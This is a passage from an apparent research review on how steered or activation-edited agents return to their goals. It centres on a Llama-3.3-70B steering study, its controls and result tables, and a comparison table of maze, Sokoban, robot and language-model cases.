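McKenzie and colleagues came closest to separating the explanations, using a language model whose own text served as its environment. They asked the model, Llama-3.3-70B, 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet or add two fractions, while strengthening one internal feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

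The model openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In about half of these (3.8% of all responses), its last attempt was better than its first. Without steering, none of the tested models restarted in 7,892 responses, which shows that the steering caused the restarts. Steering vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of successful restarts (3.6%), so the result does not depend on how the researchers chose the direction.

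McKenzie and colleagues also tried using a judge to detect gradual, unannounced returns, but it was unreliable. On the responses it rated highest, its scores averaged 8.2 out of 10, while a person's averaged 3.3.

In one control, the unsteered model continued from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses, presented as the start of its own answer. This is the language-model version of starting an unedited agent where the edited one ended up. It also removes the edit's effect on the stored activations, because the model recomputes them from the text alone.

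| Model | Off-topic text supplied | Restarted | Restarts that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 500 characters | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered | 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered | 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered | 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout | none | 2–3% | about 50% |

Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't sense the edit, so the restarts are an example of feedback. Steering seems to interfere, making restarts both rarer and less successful. The difference in how often the model restarted is less certain than the difference in success, because the researchers left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early, which lowered its measured restart rate.

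McKenzie and colleagues used the other control to study what kept the model on topic after a restart, while the steering was still on. A few on-topic sentences may be enough to keep the rest on topic, because a language model tends to continue text the way it began. To test this, they took 447 successful recoveries and compared the model's text after each restart with two alternatives, all under steering. A separate judge scored how relevant each text was.

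| Text under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The supplied opening, which was as long as the model's own corrected text, raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own correction raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

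The rest could still come from the text, because a correction that names the mistake may be a stronger guide than an ordinary on-topic paragraph. It could also come from inside the network. The 26 features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of these responses as in responses that needed no correction, and they stayed about twice as active after the restart. Switching them off cut the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce it. However, about half of the 26 were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text, so the group does not simply detect off-topic text.

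Selection may also explain part of the gap. The comparison included the 447 responses because their restarts had worked. The continuations of supplied openings were not selected for success, so their average includes failures. A fairer comparison would include every restart, successful or not.

McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on answers that went off topic and then corrected themselves. They readjusted the steering strength for each version so that first attempts were equally poor. Versions trained on more of these examples restarted more often, but their restarts were no more likely to help. None of the versions trained under steering, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would work better.

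### How far this carries over to other agents

A language model can always start again, because an off-topic paragraph doesn't prevent it from writing a good one next. A Sokoban agent that has pushed a box into a corner can't get it back out, and a robot may have to put down one object before it can pick up another. A language model's success after restarting is therefore weak evidence of how often a physical agent could repair its mistakes.

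The language model also has more information than the maze agent. Its question stays in its context, much as the real cheese stays in the maze agent's image, but it can also reread everything it has written and notice the mistake. A memoryless agent sees only its current situation. It can leave a wrong corridor because its policy leads out of that corridor, even if nothing in the network detects that it went wrong.

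The controls carry over better than the percentages do. To reproduce the second control, researchers could place a still-edited agent partway along its usual route and compare it with an edited agent that had returned to the same point by itself. If the policy is memoryless and everything else in the environment matches, any difference in their behaviour must be due to chance. If a recurrent agent that returned by itself stays on the route more often than one placed there, its memory must account for the difference.

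### The cases compared

In the table, "sustained" means that the edit was still running when the researchers measured the outcome.

| Case | Memory | Edit | What returned | Explanations still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Mini and colleagues | None | Sustained | Some runs still went to the old corner; a turn back was not measured | Redundancy, a competing goal, or a poor imitation of cheese |
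| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | Hidden state | Four steps | The goal, by a new and shorter path | All three |
| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues, without the block on the short route | Hidden state | Until the first step or push | Unclear, as the agent may never have left its usual route | All three, or an edit too weak to change the route |
| Mazes and arcade games, Li and colleagues | Hidden state | One step of random noise | The hidden state's usual cycle, slowly in two games | Stable dynamics learned in training, feedback, or a short memory |
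| Walking robot, Rush and colleagues | Hidden state | Brief push | The hidden state's usual cycle, sometimes with the gait shifted in time | Stable dynamics learned in training, or feedback |
| Gridworld, Poupart and colleagues, contrastive vector | None | Sustained | Nothing, because the edit missed the decision | None needed |
| Football, Poupart and colleagues | None | Sustained | No full return, as passing stayed higher over the match | None needed |
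| Robot arms, Babu and colleagues | None | Sustained | Height and speed stayed near normal on LIBERO | Feedback, weak or badly aimed edits, or the limits of the task |
| Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues | Its text and stored activations | Sustained | The topic, after 3.8% of responses restarted and improved | Feedback for the restart; feedback, internal features or selection for what followed |

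The Sokoban agent that replanned is the case with the most explanations still open, but it would also be one of the easiest to test, because researchers can already read its plan square by square. They could start a fresh agent from the board as it stood when the edit ended. If the fresh agent formed the same path at the same speed, the edited agent would not have needed any surviving part of its old plan.
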